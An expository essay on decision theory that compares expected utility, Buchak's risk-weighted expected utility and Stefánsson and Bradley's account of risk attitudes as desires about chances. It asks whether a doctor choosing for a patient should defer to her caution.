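# Whether attitudes to risk are part of a person's values or part of their reasoning

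## Choosing under risk: beliefs, values and the attitude to risk

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose, given what she wants and what she believes. Most real choices involve risk, because she does not know for certain what each option will lead to, though she can often judge how likely each outcome is. Two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is and still choose differently because one is more cautious. Philosophers and economists call this a difference in *risk attitude*, and they disagree about what a risk attitude is. Some count it among a person's desires. Others treat it as a way of pursuing what she desires, and others suspect that it is, at least often, an error about what a gamble is worth. The disagreement matters most when someone else chooses for her, such as a doctor, a relative, a financial adviser or a government department.

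### A choice between two treatments

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma (2022) describes a patient with a life-threatening condition choosing between two treatments. The treatments affect only the length of her life, not its quality, and she values each remaining year equally.

- Treatment 1: she loses 2 years of life for certain.
- Treatment 2: she has a 10% chance of losing 18 years, and otherwise loses none.

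Treatment 2 has an expected loss of 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.8 years, against 2 years for Treatment 1, so a patient who looks only at the average picks Treatment 2. But someone could understandably prefer Treatment 1. She would lose about ten more weeks on average, and in return she would avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 18 years.

Both choices seem rationally permissible to Thoma. The view that more than one risk attitude is rational for the same values and credences is called *permissiveness under risk*. In *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, Makins (2023) describes a growing consensus in its favour.

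Thoma's patient counts all years equally, which rules out a reason for preferring Treatment 1 that has nothing to do with caution. If she cared much more about the next decade than about the one after it, losing 18 years might be more than ten times as bad for her as losing 2, because the larger loss would reach into the years she values most. Treatment 1 would then be better on average, even if she were not cautious. Health economists make a similar assumption when they count quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), a unit that gives less weight to time in poor health. They treat losing two QALYs as exactly twice as bad as losing one.

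### Expected utility and indifference to spread

A person's *credence* in something is how likely she takes it to be, as a number from 0 to 1. Her *utility* for an outcome is a number for how much she values it. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = p(o₁)·u(o₁) + p(o₂)·u(o₂) + … + p(oₙ)·u(oₙ)

Here o₁ to oₙ are the possible outcomes of option A, p gives their probabilities and u their utilities. Under expected utility theory, a rational person prefers the option with the highest sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which means taking suitable means to whatever ends one has. For a patient who values all years equally, the natural utility for losing x years is −x. Treatment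 1 then has an expected utility of −2 and Treatment 2 has −1.8, so a patient who follows the theory prefers Treatment 2.

The rule of maximising expected utility takes no account of how widely the outcomes spread around their average. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two bets on a fair coin, with payoffs in units of value. One wins 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. The other wins 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Both average 4.5, so someone who maximises expected utility is indifferent between them, but hardly anyone else would be.

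A *risk-neutral* person is indifferent to spread in this way. A *risk-averse* person prefers less spread at the same average. For example, she would rather have $50 for certain than a coin flip between $0 and $100. A *risk-seeking* person prefers more spread at the same average. The patient who takes Treatment 1 does more than the definition of risk aversion requires, since she accepts a slightly worse average to avoid the spread.

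### How common caution is

The standard laboratory measure of attitudes to risk comes from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). They gave students and business-school staff at three American universities a list of ten choices between two lotteries. The safer lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same in both lotteries and rose from one in ten in the first choice to certainty in the last. Someone who looked only at average winnings would take the safer lottery four times and then switch. Holt and Laury classed people who made more than four safe choices as risk-averse and those who made fewer as risk-seeking. They also repeated the exercise with prizes twenty times as large, sometimes for cash and sometimes as a hypothetical question.

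| Stakes | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, paid in cash | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| Twenty times higher, paid in cash | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| Twenty times higher, hypothetical | 56% | 29% | 15% |

Most participants were cautious even over a few dollars, and larger sums of real money made them more cautious. Of the 150 people who faced the larger cash prizes, 84 chose more cautiously than they had at low stakes and 20 chose less cautiously. Of the 18 who played for ninety times the original stakes, six refused the riskier lottery until its higher prize was certain. The hypothetical row shows that people who only imagined the larger prizes underestimated how careful they would be with real ones, so questionnaires may understate people's caution.

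Risk aversion also appears outside American campuses. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that when Hans Binswanger offered farmers in India lotteries with prizes that sometimes exceeded a month's income, nearly all the farmers were somewhat risk-averse.

These results are about winning money, however, and the patient stands to lose years. In a lottery study, Laury found most people risk-averse over gains but roughly risk-neutral over losses. The size of the probability seems to matter too. In *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund had people price simple gambles with real payoffs. On average, the prices showed risk aversion over low-probability losses, and a 10% chance of losing 18 years is a loss of that kind. These studies don't give a precise figure for Treatment 1, but a preference for it would not be odd.

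### What a helper corrects and what a helper respects

People who help others choose ordinarily correct their false beliefs but respect their desires, including some they find strange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes a man who tries to jump out of a window, and a bystander who thinks it legitimate to interfere only with mistakes about facts. The bystander may restrain the man if he jumps because he believes he will float gently to the ground, but not if he jumps because he believes it is important to be spontaneous. John Stuart Mill gives a similar example of a man about to walk across a damaged bridge. Someone who cannot warn him may hold him back long enough to learn whether he knows about the damage. Whether anyone may keep holding him once it turns out that he does know is much more controversial.

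A doctor can apply the same habits to the patient. If the patient wants Treatment 1 because she has misread the 10% as 40%, which would put the expected loss from Treatment 2 at 7.2 years, the doctor should tell her the right number. If she says she cares little about living past eighty, the doctor may be surprised but will normally plan around that preference.

Suppose no explanation of either kind applies. She knows that the chance is 10% and values all her years equally, but she still asks for Treatment 1. If her preference is a kind of desire, the doctor should presumably respect it as he would any other desire. If it is more like a false belief, he has a reason to talk her out of it, or even to act on a better estimate when she cannot choose for herself. But it might be neither, and instead be one of several reasonable ways of pursuing years of life. In that case, his habits of respecting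 desires and correcting false beliefs don't settle what he should do.

*Deference* means choosing for a person by her own attitude to risk rather than by one's own or an outside standard. A doctor who defers to his patient gives her Treatment 1. *Means paternalism* means interfering, for a person's good, with how she pursues her ends while leaving the ends alone. A doctor is a means paternalist if he overrides his patient and gives her Treatment 2 because she would lose fewer years on average.

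Weak paternalism, in the encyclopedia's sense, allows interference with a person's means only when they are likely to defeat the person's own ends. The encyclopedia's example is someone who really prefers safety to convenience but doesn't wear a seatbelt. It is much less clear that Treatment 1 defeats the patient's ends. Nine times in ten it leaves her two years worse off than Treatment 2 would have, and one time in ten it leaves her sixteen years better off. Risk-neutral and risk-averse people disagree about whether that is a poor way to pursue a long life.

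### Two readings of utility

Part of the dispute is about what "utility" means. Early writers on gambling, including Pascal, averaged sums of money. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer proposed averaging utility instead, partly because a given sum seems to satisfy people less the more they already have. Thoma explains in *Decision Theory* that this left open the question of what utility was.

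On the *realist* reading, utility is a real measure of how much someone values an outcome. Jeremy Bentham took it to be pleasure and the absence of pain, and modern realists usually take it to be strength of desire. On the *constructivist* reading, utility is only a convenient summary of preferences. This reading draws support from theorems by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later by Leonard Savage. They proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, some utility function exists on which she always prefers the option with the highest expected utility. For a constructivist, that is enough, even if the numbers don't match anything she would report about her feelings.

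The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about the patient. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so we can set the utility of losing no years at 0 and the utility of losing 18 years at −18. Treatment 2 then has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−18) = −1.8. The expected utility of Treatment 1 is the utility of losing 2 years. Treatment 1 therefore has the higher expected utility exactly when the utility of losing 2 years is above −1.8, that is, when losing 2 years is less than a tenth as bad as losing 18.

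For a realist, the patient's own valuations determine the utility of losing 2 years. She values all years equally, so losing 2 years is a ninth as bad as losing 18 and has a utility of −2. Her choice of Treatment 1 therefore departs from expected utility theory.

Constructivists instead infer the figure from the choice. Since she chose Treatment 1, the figure must be less than a tenth. If the utility of losing 2 years is −1.5, for instance, she maximises expected utility after all. Each of the first two years lost now lowers her utility by 0.75, and each of the next sixteen by a little over 1. Her caution is now represented by the curve in her utility function.

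*Risk and Tradeoffs* (Buchak) illustrates the drawback of this with two characters, Alice and Bob, who would both take $50 over a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy. Bob would get as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but he prefers a guaranteed amount. Expected utility theory must give them both a utility function on which the first $50 adds more than the second, but this accurately describes only what Alice values. A realist would therefore say that the theory gets Bob wrong. A constructivist can reply that the function never described Bob's feelings. But the difference between Alice and Bob matters even for decisions that involve no gamble. If they each already had $50, a friend with another $50 to give away would do more good by giving it to Bob.

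The laboratory results are ambiguous in the same way. Holt and Laury found that one curved utility function, with an allowance for random error, closely fits their participants' choices for prizes from a few dollars to several hundred. That fit doesn't show how many participants were like Alice and how many were like Bob. But Alice's explanation looks strained for prizes of less than $4, because it is hard to believe that a fourth dollar is worth noticeably less to anyone than the first.

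The problem has practical consequences in health economics, where the standard gamble measures how bad a medical condition is by asking people what chance of death they would accept in exchange for a cure. A cautious person accepts only a small chance, so her condition looks milder than she finds it. Thoma points out that the method properly measures value only on the assumption of risk neutrality, which believers in permissiveness doubt.

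The constructivist reading therefore doesn't settle the question for the doctor. It combines how much the patient values her years and how she feels about risk into a single number, so a doctor who wants to respect the first but is unsure about the second can't use that number to separate them. A utility curve also can't represent every kind of caution. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make but that no assignment of utilities fits. Buchak responds by representing caution with a separate function, alongside utility and credence.

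## The risk function as a third component of preference

Buchak's function enters at one particular point in the calculation, which is easiest to find after rearranging the formula for expected utility.

### Starting from the worst outcome

Take a gamble with a worse outcome x₁ and a better outcome x₂, where p is the probability of the better one. Its expected utility is

(1 − p)·u(x₁) + p·u(x₂) = u(x₁) + p·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

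The two sides are algebraically equal, but the right-hand side describes the gamble differently. Whoever takes the gamble is sure to do at least as well as the worse outcome and may do better, with the possible improvement weighted by its probability. Treatment 2 brings a loss of 18 years at worst, with a 90% chance of improving on that by 18 years, so its value is −18 + 0.9 × 18 = −1.8, as before.

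Buchak keeps the starting point and the improvement but changes the weight. Under expected utility theory, everyone who agrees on the utilities and the probabilities must give the improvement the same weight, p. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where r is the person's own *risk function*. It turns the probability of doing at least this well into the weight that the improvement receives. The result is the gamble's *risk-weighted expected utility* (REU):

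REU = u(x₁) + r(p)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

Buchak's usual example of a cautious risk function is r(p) = p². A patient with this function gives a 90% chance a weight of 0.9² = 0.81, so for her Treatment 2 is worth

−18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42

Treatment 1 has only one outcome, so there is no improvement to weight, and its value stays at −2. She therefore prefers Treatment 1, even though she still assigns equal utility to every year.

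A much less cautious patient would also prefer Treatment 1. The patient prefers it whenever −18 + 18·r(0.9) is less than −2, which means r(0.9), the weight given to a 90% chance, only has to be below 8/9, or about 0.889. Among functions of the form r(p) = pˣ, any exponent above about 1.12 is enough.

For gambles with more than two outcomes, the rule climbs from the worst outcome to the best and weights each step by r of the probability of getting at least that far:

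REU(g) = u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here x₁ to xₙ run from worst to best, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. Buchak's example is a gamble that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. The gambler is sure of $1, has a ½ chance of at least $1 more, and has a ¼ chance of another $2 beyond that. If each dollar is worth the same to her, the expected utility is 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 2. With r(p) = p², the weights ½ and ¼ shrink to ¼ and 1/16, and the gamble is worth 1.375.

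### The shape of the function

Buchak places few limits on r. It must be 0 for an impossibility and 1 for a certainty, and it must never fall as the probability rises. These limits ensure that a gamble is never worth less than its worst outcome or more than its best, and that raising the chance of a good outcome never makes it worse. If r(p) = p, the rule reduces to expected utility. If r(p) is the square root of p, the person is risk-seeking, and Treatment 2 is worth about −0.92 to her. At the cautious extreme, r is 0 for every probability short of certainty, and only the worst outcome counts, a policy decision theorists call *maximin*. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, shows that allowing weights without a finite limit yields a wider family of rules, which can incorporate maximin preferences, their optimistic opposite, or both.

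A risk-averse person has a convex risk function. The graph of a convex function such as p² lies below the diagonal r(p) = p, so each possible improvement counts for less than its probability. Briggs's (2015) review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* applies the words "concave" and "convex" to the wrong attitudes.

A convex r also gives the same increase in probability more weight when the probability is already high. With r(p) = p², raising the chance of an improvement from 0% to 10% adds 0.01 to its weight, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.19. Buchak contrasts this with the usual account of risk aversion, in which an extra dollar is worth less the more dollars someone already has.

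So the same change in money can matter more or less depending on which outcome of a gamble it affects. Ahmed, reviewing *Risk and Rationality*, gives the example of a coin flip that wins or loses $1. For someone who values each extra dollar equally and has r(p) = p², the flip is worth minus 50 cents. It would become acceptable to her if the losing outcome improved by about 67 cents or the winning outcome by $2.

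Alice and Bob both took $50 over a coin flip between $0 and $100, but the risk function lets us describe them differently. Alice has a curved utility function and her risk function can be neutral, while Bob has a straight utility function and a convex risk function. If Bob's risk function is p², the flip is worth $25 to him.

There is also evidence that curved utility can't fully explain caution about small sums. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose a person would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110, however rich or poor she is. If she maximises expected utility and her utility curve never bends upwards, she must also refuse a flip between losing $1,000 and winning any amount of money, and hardly anyone is that cautious. A risk function doesn't have this consequence. Someone who values money evenly and has r(½) = 0.47 would refuse the small flip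 but accept one between losing $1,000 and winning $1,150.

### The choices that no utilities fit

Allais's choices support the same point with far fewer assumptions. Buchak presents them as two decisions, one between L1 and L2 and one between L3 and L4.

| Lottery | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 90% | none | 10% |
| L2 | 89% | 11% | none |
| L3 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
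| L4 | none | 100% | none |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because both lotteries will probably pay nothing and L1 offers a larger prize at almost the same odds. The same people often prefer L4 to L3, because L4 guarantees a million dollars and L3 might pay nothing.

No assignment of utilities makes both preferences maximise expected utility. For someone who prefers L1 to L2,

0.9·u($0) + 0.1·u($5m) > 0.89·u($0) + 0.11·u($1m)

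Taking 0.89·u($0) from both sides leaves

0.01·u($0) + 0.1·u($5m) > 0.11·u($1m)

If the same person prefers L4 to L3, then

u($1m) > 0.01·u($0) + 0.89·u($1m) + 0.1·u($5m)

Taking 0.89·u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11·u($1m) > 0.01·u($0) + 0.1·u($5m)

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. Constructivists can't escape by choosing a different curve, since every curve fails.

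Risk-weighted expected utility does fit. Set the utilities of the three prizes at 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p²:

- L1: 0.1² × 2 = 0.02
- L2: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- L3: 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901
- L4: 1

In both decisions, the lottery with the $5 million prize lowers the chance of winning anything by one percentage point but adds a 10% chance of a further improvement, which has a weight of 0.01. Going from 11% down to 10% reduces the weight by only 0.0021, so the exchange is worth making, while going from certainty down to 99% reduces it by 0.0199, so the exchange isn't worth making. Any utility for $5 million from about 1.22 to 2.98, not just the 2 used here, gives the same pattern with this risk function.

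### When the safe million is itself a gamble

Someone who wins a million dollars might go on to enjoy a long and comfortable retirement or lose everything in a lawsuit, so the money is not really a final outcome. Under expected utility theory, she can ignore this uncertainty when choosing between options, because replacing the range of possible lives with their average utility never changes which option is best, whereas under Buchak's rule it can.

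Thoma and Weisberg's *Risk writ large* (2017) illustrates the problem with a gamble that has three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², its value is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. Merging the two lower outcomes gives a single outcome worth ¼, the value that the rule assigns to an even chance of 0 or 1. The gamble is then a two-thirds chance of ¼ and a one-third chance of 2, and its value falls to 4/9. Buchak accepts that the rule therefore applies properly only to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything the person cares about.

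Thoma and Weisberg redescribed the Allais lotteries along these lines. They replaced each sum of money with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the sum's original utility (0, 1 or 2) and with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², L1 still ranked above L2, but L3 now ranked above L4, by 0.900 to 0.887. L4 had lost most of its appeal because it no longer offered certainty. They then tried exponents from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.01, and none restored the Allais pattern.

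A smaller standard deviation does restore it. At 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9 work. But someone with that little uncertainty would have to be sure, to more than twenty decimal places, that bad luck will never make her worse off by as much as a million dollars would make her better off. Thoma and Weisberg also think these exponents imply more caution than is plausible for such a common pattern of choice. Even with r(p) = p², a person who values every dollar equally turns down a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $299.

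Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, first disputes the inputs. For most people, $5 million is probably much less than twice as good as $1 million. The distributions of possible lives should also be skewed, rather than symmetrical bell curves. A million dollars makes a very bad life unlikely but still possible, while a life without it will probably be modest but could be wonderful. If $5 million is 1.3 times as good as $1 million and the curves are skewed in these directions, r(p) = p² gives the Allais pattern for spreads of up to 0.17.

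Buchak admits that such assumptions are speculative, and the figure of 1.3 looks low. Buchak supports it with a common textbook assumption, that utility rises with the logarithm of total wealth. On that assumption, $5 million is less than twice as good as $1 million for anyone who starts with less than about $340,000. But the ratio falls to 1.3 only for someone who starts with about $5,000.

Buchak's other reply is more convincing. People who answer a thought experiment normally accept its terms. Someone asked whether to divert a runaway trolley isn't supposed to propose jumping in front of it, and someone asked about L4 isn't supposed to worry about lawsuits. The reasons people give for choosing L4 suggest that they treat the million as safe. The pattern also appears with outcomes that people value for their own sake, such as health. In a study Buchak cites, Oliver found it in 14 of 38 participants.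 Of the seven who explained both choices, two gave reasons that fit Buchak's rule, two gave reasons that suggested shifting views of what counts as a loss, and three mixed the two. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a risk function explains some people's choices and not others'.

This reply defends the claim that the rule captures a recognisable way of reasoning, but it doesn't show that reasoning this way would lead to much caution in real life, where every option is uncertain. Thoma and Weisberg cite a remark in Buchak's book that, on plausible assumptions, people who follow the two rules would make almost the same choices once they had described their outcomes completely.

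The preference for Treatment 1 survives this kind of redescription better than the preference for L4. The patient cares only about how many years she lives, but she doesn't know how many she would have had without the illness. Suppose that number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, and that r(p) = p². She still prefers Treatment 1, but its advantage over Treatment 2 shrinks from 1.42 years to about half a year. A patient with a milder risk function could switch to Treatment 2.

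### Separating the three components

A doctor who knows only that his patient prefers Treatment 1 can't tell whether her utilities or her risk function explain that preference. He could work it out if he knew enough of her other preferences.

We can infer a person's credences from her preferences between gambles. If she prefers a gamble that wins her a holiday if it rains tomorrow to an otherwise identical gamble that wins her the holiday if it snows, she thinks rain is more likely. Buchak's theory requires her to prefer the gamble on rain whatever the prize.

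Her utilities show in the trade-offs she accepts. Suppose she is indifferent between the two gambles in each of these pairs on a coin toss:

- $10 on heads and $150 on tails, or $0 on heads and $170 on tails
- $110 on heads and $150 on tails, or $100 on heads and $170 on tails

If raising a person's payoff on heads from $0 to $10 exactly makes up for her losing $20 on tails, and so does raising it from $100 to $110, then both increases add the same utility. Repeating this with other sums measures her whole utility function in steps of equal utility.

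If we know a person's utilities and credences, we can work out a point on her risk function from a single comparison. Suppose she values each extra dollar equally, thinks a coin is fair, and finds a flip between $0 and $100 exactly as good as $25 for certain. Then r(½) must be ¼.

Buchak proves that if a person's preferences satisfy seven conditions, exactly one credence function and exactly one risk function fit those preferences, and the person's utility function is fixed except for its zero and its unit.

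The crucial condition concerns trade-offs. Expected utility theory requires that if two improvements make up for the same loss in one gamble, they do so in every gamble. Buchak requires this only among gambles that rank the events in the same way, from worst to best. In both pairs above, heads is the worse result throughout. Now consider two further pairs:

- $10 on heads and $50 on tails, or $0 on heads and $70 on tails
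- $110 on heads and $50 on tails, or $100 on heads and $70 on tails

In the pair that starts with $10, heads is again the worse result, and she is indifferent as before. In the pair that starts with $110, tails is worse. Expected utility theory requires her to be indifferent here too, but she may well prefer $100 and $70, because the other gamble adds $10 to the better result and takes $20 from the worse one. Someone who values each extra dollar equally and has r(½) = ⅓ makes these choices. She values the $110 gamble at $70 and the $100 gamble at $80.

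The last pair also distinguishes her attitude from a belief about the coin. Someone who values money evenly, maximises expected utility and thinks heads twice as likely as tails would also be indifferent in the first three pairs but, unlike her, would be indifferent in the last as well.

Economists had worked with very similar formulas since the 1980s. John Quiggin's version took the probabilities as given, and the version by David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa attached weights to events without first assigning them probabilities. Buchak adds, for a philosopher of rational choice, a way to use a person's preferences to work out her beliefs and her attitude to risk separately.

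The separation is useful to constructivists, who could not use one coin flip to tell Alice from Bob. They can still treat all three functions as summaries of preference, and Buchak usually takes no side on whether the attitudes exist independently of preferences. A doctor will find the theorem less useful. As Briggs notes, it assumes that people have preferences over an implausibly rich range of options, and no patient could answer questions about all of them. It also assumes that the patient's preferences satisfy Buchak's conditions.

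### Neither a belief nor a desire

The formula can make the patient's caution look like a false belief. For a gamble with two outcomes, it is equivalent to

r(p)·u(x₂) + [1 − r(p)]·u(x₁)

With r(p) = p², the cautious patient gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.19 when the rare outcome is bad and 0.01 when it is good, so no single misreading of the probability explains both weights. She values Treatment 2 at 0.81 × 0 + 0.19 × (−18) = −3.42, the same as a risk-neutral patient who thought the chance of losing 18 years was 19%. But the two patients would disagree about a drug with a 10% chance of adding 18 years of life and no effect otherwise. The risk-neutral patient, if she again mistook 10% for 19%, would value the drug at 3.42 years, while the cautious patient would value it at only 0.18.

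She might instead be a pessimist who thinks an event is more likely when it would hurt her. Buchak's conditions exclude this because they require her ranking of events by likelihood to stay the same whatever depends on them. A patient whose estimates shifted this way would have a problem with her beliefs, and the doctor could try to correct it.

Buchak doesn't count the risk function as a desire either. A desire concerns how the world should be, and the utility function already measures how much the patient wants each outcome. She must still decide how to pursue those outcomes when she can't be sure of getting them. She can favour an option that is certain to bring something fairly good, or one that might bring something much better. Two people who want money equally and agree about the odds can disagree about which is the better way to get it. In Buchak's words, the risk function measures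 how a person "structures the realization of his aims".

Defenders of expected utility theory reply that this question has one right answer: go by the average. Buchak thinks they still need an argument for imposing that answer on everyone, since they let people set their own utilities and credences. Defenders sometimes argue that departing from the average is a mistake about what a gamble is worth.

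Rioux (2022), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, illustrates this kind of difference with two writers, Gabriel and Jules. Each has spent two years on a first novel, and the same six publishers have rejected both manuscripts. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely, but Jules gives up and Gabriel keeps revising. According to Rioux, Gabriel gives more weight to the chance that persevering will go very well because he keeps his attention on how good success would be. Both men can be rational on Buchak's theory, whereas on expected utility theory the same choice is rational for both, unless persevering and giving up have equal expected utility.

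In *Risk and motivation*, Murray and Buchak (2019) argue that risk attitudes belong to the will. Philosophers disagree about what, besides belief, determines what a person is motivated to do. Some say desires, others say judgements about values or reasons, and others say states of the will such as intentions. Murray and Buchak argue that neither desires nor judgements about reasons settle how much risk to take, so the will must. They describe a risk attitude as a "self-governing policy" for weighting one's desires or reasons, an idea they take from Michael Bratman. It resembles a resolution to put family before work, which changes what someone does when the two conflict but not how much she cares about either. In their view, such policies do much more than break occasional ties, because most everyday decisions depend on an attitude to risk.

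They make a good case that something besides belief and desire fills the gap, if there is one, but it is less clear that this must be an intention. Gabriel's habit of attention would also fill it, and he needn't have chosen that habit or even noticed it. The difference could matter to the doctor. If his patient has a policy about medical risks, he can ask her what it is and whether she wants to keep it. If her caution depends on where her attention falls, he might change it just by mentioning the nine good chances before the one bad one.

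### From a separate component to a value

The risk function is a person's own and is separate from her beliefs, but that doesn't show that it is one of her values. An economist who regards all risk weighting as a bias could use the same formula to describe the bias, and could estimate r from the same choices. Buchak treats it as a further question whether such weighting belongs in a theory of rational preference or only in an account of how people depart from one. She includes it in the theory, partly because many people stand by their Allais choices after hearing the case against them.

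Even then, Buchak interprets it as an *instrumental risk attitude*, a way of pursuing one's ends rather than one of the ends themselves. The patient wants years of life, and her caution is how she pursues them. If that is right, a doctor can't defend giving her Treatment 1 simply by saying that he respects what she wants. She wants as many years as possible, and a colleague who prefers Treatment 2 would be a means paternalist, and he could say that he wants the same for her.

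Buchak holds that each person may decide how to weigh the worst case against the best. But this is a claim about what a person may rationally do, and the colleague can accept it. He can agree that Treatment 1 is a reasonable choice and still ask why the patient's way of pursuing more years should bind him when he chooses for her.

The doctor would have a shorter answer if the patient's caution were a desire. To show that it is, he would have to reject Buchak's assumption that she cares only about length of life here. Perhaps she also minds facing a one-in-ten chance of losing 18 years, whether or not she loses them.

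## Risk attitudes as desires about chances

A patient who minds the one-in-ten chance itself has a *non-instrumental risk attitude*, meaning she cares about chances or riskiness for their own sake. In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) argue that all risk attitudes are non-instrumental. On their view, a cautious person and a risk-neutral person want different things.

### Valuing chances as well as outcomes

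Their account builds on a decision theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965. Jeffrey assigned a desirability, V, to propositions, which can describe anything that might be true and not only final outcomes. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways it could be true, weighted by the person's credences. If A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / P(A or B)

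Suppose the patient thinks a letter from the hospital is equally likely to bring news worth 4 to her or news worth −10. The letter's arrival then has a desirability of −3.

Stefánsson and Bradley add propositions about chances, such as "the chance of losing 18 years is 10%", to the things a person can desire. A chance in this sense is a feature of the world, like the fairness of a coin, whereas a credence is a person's degree of belief. Choosing Treatment 2 makes the proposition about the 10% chance true, and the patient can find that proposition more or less desirable, like any other.

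Expected utility theory requires *linearity*: the desirability of a lottery must be the average of the desirabilities of its prizes, weighted by their chances. A 10% chance of losing 18 years must then be worth −1.8 to the patient. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require this, and Stefánsson and Bradley don't add the requirement. She may rate the 10% chance at −3.42, the value that Buchak's rule gave with r(p) = p², and still count every year equally. If she rates other chances in the same pattern, a 50% chance of losing 18 years is worth −13.5 to her and a 90% chance −17.82. Reducing the risk from 10% to zero is then worth 3.42 years to her, but reducing it from 100% to 90% is worth only 0.18.

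On this account, a risk attitude is the shape of the relation between how much someone values a good and how much she values chances of it. Plotted as a curve, the relation looks much like Buchak's risk function, but the curve only summarises those two sets of desires. Its shape can also differ from one good to another. Buchak's theorem gives each person a single risk function, whereas Stefánsson and Bradley see no reason why a gambler who is risk-neutral in the casino shouldn't be extremely cautious about his health.

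Giving up linearity commits them to a claim about how the patient feels afterwards. Linearity goes together with what they call *chance neutrality*, which means that once someone knows whether an outcome has happened, she doesn't care how likely it was. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of Treatment 2 is an average of two possibilities. Either she loses 18 years, having had a 10% chance of losing them, or she loses none, having had the same chance. If the chance made neither possibility better or worse, the average would be −1.8. For it to be −3.42, at least one possibility must be worse for her because of the chance.

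In Buchak's theory, a patient with a convex risk function can look back on either result without caring what the odds were. Stefánsson and Bradley think it is rational to care. In their view, chance neutrality restricts what people may value, and consistency among a person's values doesn't require it.

### The case against a separate risk function

Stefánsson and Bradley reject Buchak's claim that the risk function isn't a desire. They argue that just as people try to make the world fit their desires, cautious people try to make it fit their caution, by turning down bets and hedging those they already hold. A cautious person would prefer a world in which she has $5 to one in which she has a bet that pays $5 on average. If caution is a way of structuring the pursuit of one's aims, as Buchak says, the cautious person also wants to structure it that way.

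That shows that cautious people want safer prospects, which Buchak needn't deny. Someone with toothache may rearrange her week to get a dentist's appointment, but she wants the appointment only for the relief. The patient may likewise want Treatment 1 as her preferred means to more years of life. Both accounts predict that she will hedge, so we can't tell from her hedging whether she wants the treatment's safety as a means or for its own sake.

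Stefánsson and Bradley's other argument involves choices on which the accounts differ. In one example, you know that one coin is fair and that another has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. You are equally confident of heads on each, but many people would pay more for a bet on the fair coin, which is called *ambiguity aversion*. Buchak's rule gives the two bets the same value because the credences and prizes are the same. Stefánsson and Bradley's account can value them differently, because a bet on the fair coin definitely gives you a half chance of the prize, while a bet on the other coin gives you either no chance or certainty. Anyone who values an increase from no chance to a half chance more than an increase from a half chance to certainty will prefer the fair coin.

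But this explanation fits the cautious patient poorly, because she has the opposite pattern. For her, the last steps towards certain safety matter most. Suppose that the 10% reflects ignorance and not chance. One patient in ten has a gene that guarantees the loss of 18 years under Treatment 2, the others are safe, and no test is available. On Stefánsson and Bradley's account, Treatment 2 is now worth 0.1 × (−18) + 0.9 × 0 = −1.8 to her, and she should switch to it. On Buchak's rule, it is still worth −3.42. A patient who refused a 10% chance but accepted a 10% probability of having a dangerous gene would be unusual, since people tend to be warier of unknown chances than of known ones.

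Stefánsson and Bradley raise a similar objection to cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which chances also matter more and more near certainty. They avoid it themselves by supposing that additional money, like additional chance, is worth less the more someone has. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the median participant valued a 95% chance of $100 at only $78. Stefánsson and Bradley explain that such people value that chance highly but value $78 almost as highly as $100. This explanation doesn't work for the patient, because she values every year equally. If she rates the 10% chance below −1.8, she must prefer the version with the gene.

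This is also awkward in practice. A doctor's estimate of a 10% risk usually comes from counting how many earlier patients did badly, and that count doesn't show whether those patients were unlucky or had something in common that explains their outcomes.

### Riskiness as a cost of its own

Weirich (2020), in *Rational responses to risks*, also treats caution as a dislike of risk but keeps it apart from the value of the outcomes. Weirich distinguishes two kinds of risk: a chance of a bad event, and the volatility of an act's possible outcomes. According to the book's chapter *Evaluation of an Act*, the utility of an act is the sum of two parts:

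U(act) = expected utility ignoring the act's risk + intrinsic utility of the act's risk

For Treatment 2, the first part is −1.8. The patient will prefer Treatment 1 if her dislike of the risk is equivalent to more than 0.2 years. Weirich justifies adding the parts by arguing that a person can evaluate each independently of the other. As Thoma notes, Weirich accepts different degrees of risk aversion as rational but rules out risk-seeking, which Stefánsson and Bradley allow.

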